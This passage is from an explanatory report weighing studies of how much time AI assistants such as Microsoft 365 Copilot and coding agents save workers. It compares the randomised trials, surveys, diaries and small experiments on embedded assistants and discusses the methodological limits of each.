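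The logs don't measure the quality of the emails, and they count email time from when someone opens a message. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week, probably because they read Copilot's summaries instead. If they read some of those summaries outside the email program, part of the measured saving is time they spent reading elsewhere. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and its marketing staff recruited the firms, which may have been unusually keen on Copilot. Random assignment still makes the study much better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

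### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. The trial gave Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. Near the end, a survey asked them to choose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The team took the midpoint of each person's chosen range, counting the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

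Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Just 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. Under the extreme assumption that the people who didn't answer saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

The estimate is plausible, since the randomised study found a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone, or about 16 minutes per working day. But the survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether respondents guessed well.

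*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about the same product in the same months. The department took part in the government trial and studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. For one week, licence holders recorded each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. They also recorded whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time as a loss.

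Counting discarded and unnecessary work can greatly reduce the estimated time saved. Suppose someone uses Copilot for four briefings, spends 20 minutes on each and thinks each would have taken 50 minutes by hand, an apparent saving of 30 minutes per briefing. If they discard one, and wrote another only because Copilot made it easy, those two count as losses of 20 minutes each. The average saving falls to (30 + 30 − 20 − 20) ÷ 4 = 5 minutes per briefing.

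With this adjustment, the department found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot. The evaluation found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it.

The two reports' findings on Copilot therefore conflict less than they seem to. One is based on a single overall guess from each user. For the other, the department's evaluators asked about individual tasks, subtracted wasted ones and looked for effects beyond the user's own estimate. The department's method is better, but it still relies on people's guesses about work they didn't do. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary. The evaluators also interviewed just six colleagues without Copilot, who could easily have missed a gain of 20 minutes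 a day. Counting every extra task as a loss is also harsh, because some of those briefings may have been useful.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can be wrong about whether an assistant saves them time. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They mostly used it in their code editor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, as Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

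This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. It is still a good reason not to accept the 26-minute figure at face value, though it doesn't prove that civil servants made the same mistake.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

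METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, and some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off joining. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long each task took.

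In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that the more recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, and the change among the returning developers supports it. But the argument that the true effect is even larger relies partly on developers' expectations, which were wrong in the first trial. Both trials also predate the current models, so they don't measure how much time a developer saves today.

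### Inside the application or in a separate window

None of these trials isolates the effect of putting the assistant inside the application. Both groups in the Copilot study could use other AI tools, including ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't record who did. A dashboard company needs to know whether its own assistant would save users more time than a chatbot in another browser tab.

An embedded assistant can be disappointing even when compared with having no assistant. For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a web application, much like an ordinary dashboard, for managing users, posts and permissions. They had 73 students do 16 short tasks in it, such as deleting a post or creating a user. Some had no assistant, some could use one if they liked, and the rest were told to rely on it as much as possible.

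| Average per task | No assistant | Assistant available | Told to rely on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 48.2 s | 51.9 s | 46.6 s |
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The assistant reduced clicking but had no significant effect on time. Dizon and colleagues conclude that its main benefit may be less effort. Tasks of under a minute probably left little time to save, since typing "delete the post about the sale" and waiting for the reply can take as long as finding the post. The assistant might save time on a longer task, such as searching half a dozen tabs for a broken route. The researchers had also chosen the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, partly for its speed and low cost.

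To isolate the effect of embedding, an experiment would give people the same model with the same information about their work, once inside the application and once in a separate window. Very few experiments come close, and those that do are small:

- Teufelberger and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-for-X*, tested a small menu that opens over programs such as Word and Outlook and sends the selected text to an ordinary chatbot page in the background. Fourteen people used it for writing, reading and coding, and did similar tasks with ChatGPT in its own window.
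- *DirectGPT* (2023) had 12 people edit text, code and pictures with the same model in two ways. They could either select the part they wanted to change or describe it in a chat.
- Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, compared help placed in the page, such as a highlighted button or a short note beside it, with advice in the side panel of ChatGPT Atlas. Twelve people used unfamiliar data tools with each kind of help.

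| | Time inside the work | Time with the separate chat | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teufelberger and colleagues | 382 s for all tasks | 436 s | Not compared, since people continued until the work was correct |
| *DirectGPT* | 56 s per task | 117 s | People ran out of time on 8% of tasks, compared with 35% in the chat |
| Hao and colleagues | 182 s per task | 242 s | All answers correct, compared with 91.7% |

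The first experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of embedding, but its overall difference could easily be due to chance. The only task that was significantly faster was rewriting a paragraph, which took 32 seconds instead of 51. The savings in the other two experiments are larger, but those experiments changed more than the assistant's location. *DirectGPT* also let people undo a change or reuse an earlier request with one click. In the third experiment, the two kinds of help came from different systems, and the difference in correct answers wasn't statistically significant.

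The third experiment suggests how a separate panel can slow people down. When people asked which car used the least fuel, the chat usually gave sensible advice to sort the chart, but they struggled to find the small, unlabelled sort icon while reading instructions elsewhere on the screen. Some compared only the cars they could see and chose the wrong one. A side panel in a dashboard would have the same problem, even though the company calls it embedded.

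Whether the assistant can make the change itself may matter more than where it appears. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), 52 people had five minutes at a time to improve and personalise travel agency emails. People using a chat that only replied changed the text more slowly than people with no assistant, probably because they had to copy its suggestions across. People using a chat that put its edits into the email for them to accept were the fastest. Both chats were in the same window, so the gain came from the assistant's ability to edit the email. Emails written with the editing chat had slightly fewer mistakes than those written with the reply-only chat (11.6 compared with 12.8) and more personal recommendations (5.5 compared with 4.3), but neither difference was statistically significant.

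There is little good evidence on whether embedded assistants reduce switching between windows, which is an obvious selling point for them. *Dr. Claw* (2026) reports fewer switches in an integrated research workspace than with separate assistants, but it took the workspace's figures from live logs and the others from people's memories, which are a poor guide to switching. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 53% of developers said AI hadn't changed how often they switched contexts, and only 26% said they switched more. Yet logs showed AI users' switches rising by about 6 a month while non-users' fell by about 8. The developers had chosen whether to use AI, so the logs don't prove that it caused the rise.

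### Where the saved time goes

Some of the time an assistant saves goes into checking its work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people who used AI for parts of a task with people who gave it the whole task. The first group worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while the second worked 17.7% slower because they reviewed and debugged the AI's work instead of doing the task by hand. Differences in the people or tasks may explain part of the gap. For the shop, the result suggests asking the assistant to find the recent route changes before asking it to handle the whole investigation, at least when its repairs are hard to check.

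An assistant can also save its user time but create work for a colleague, who later has to fix a hasty repair. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested this with programmers. Those who regularly used AI finished a first task about 60% faster with it, and other developers then extended the code. On average, the second group took about 13% less time with AI-assisted code than with code written without AI, but the plausible range ran from 46% less to 33% more. The study therefore found no sign of extra work for the second group, but it can't rule out a substantial amount.

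The rest of the time may go into more work of the same kind, or into work that matters less. The department's diaries included tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, and METR's developers said they chose different tasks once they had agents. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people put the median increase in their speed at 3 times but the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reports have the problems described above, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

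In the Copilot study, the time saved on email didn't lead to more replies or more finished documents. Workers had longer stretches without email and did less email outside working hours, which is good for them even if their employer gets no extra output. Dillon and colleagues also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that widespread use of AI chatbots at work had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.
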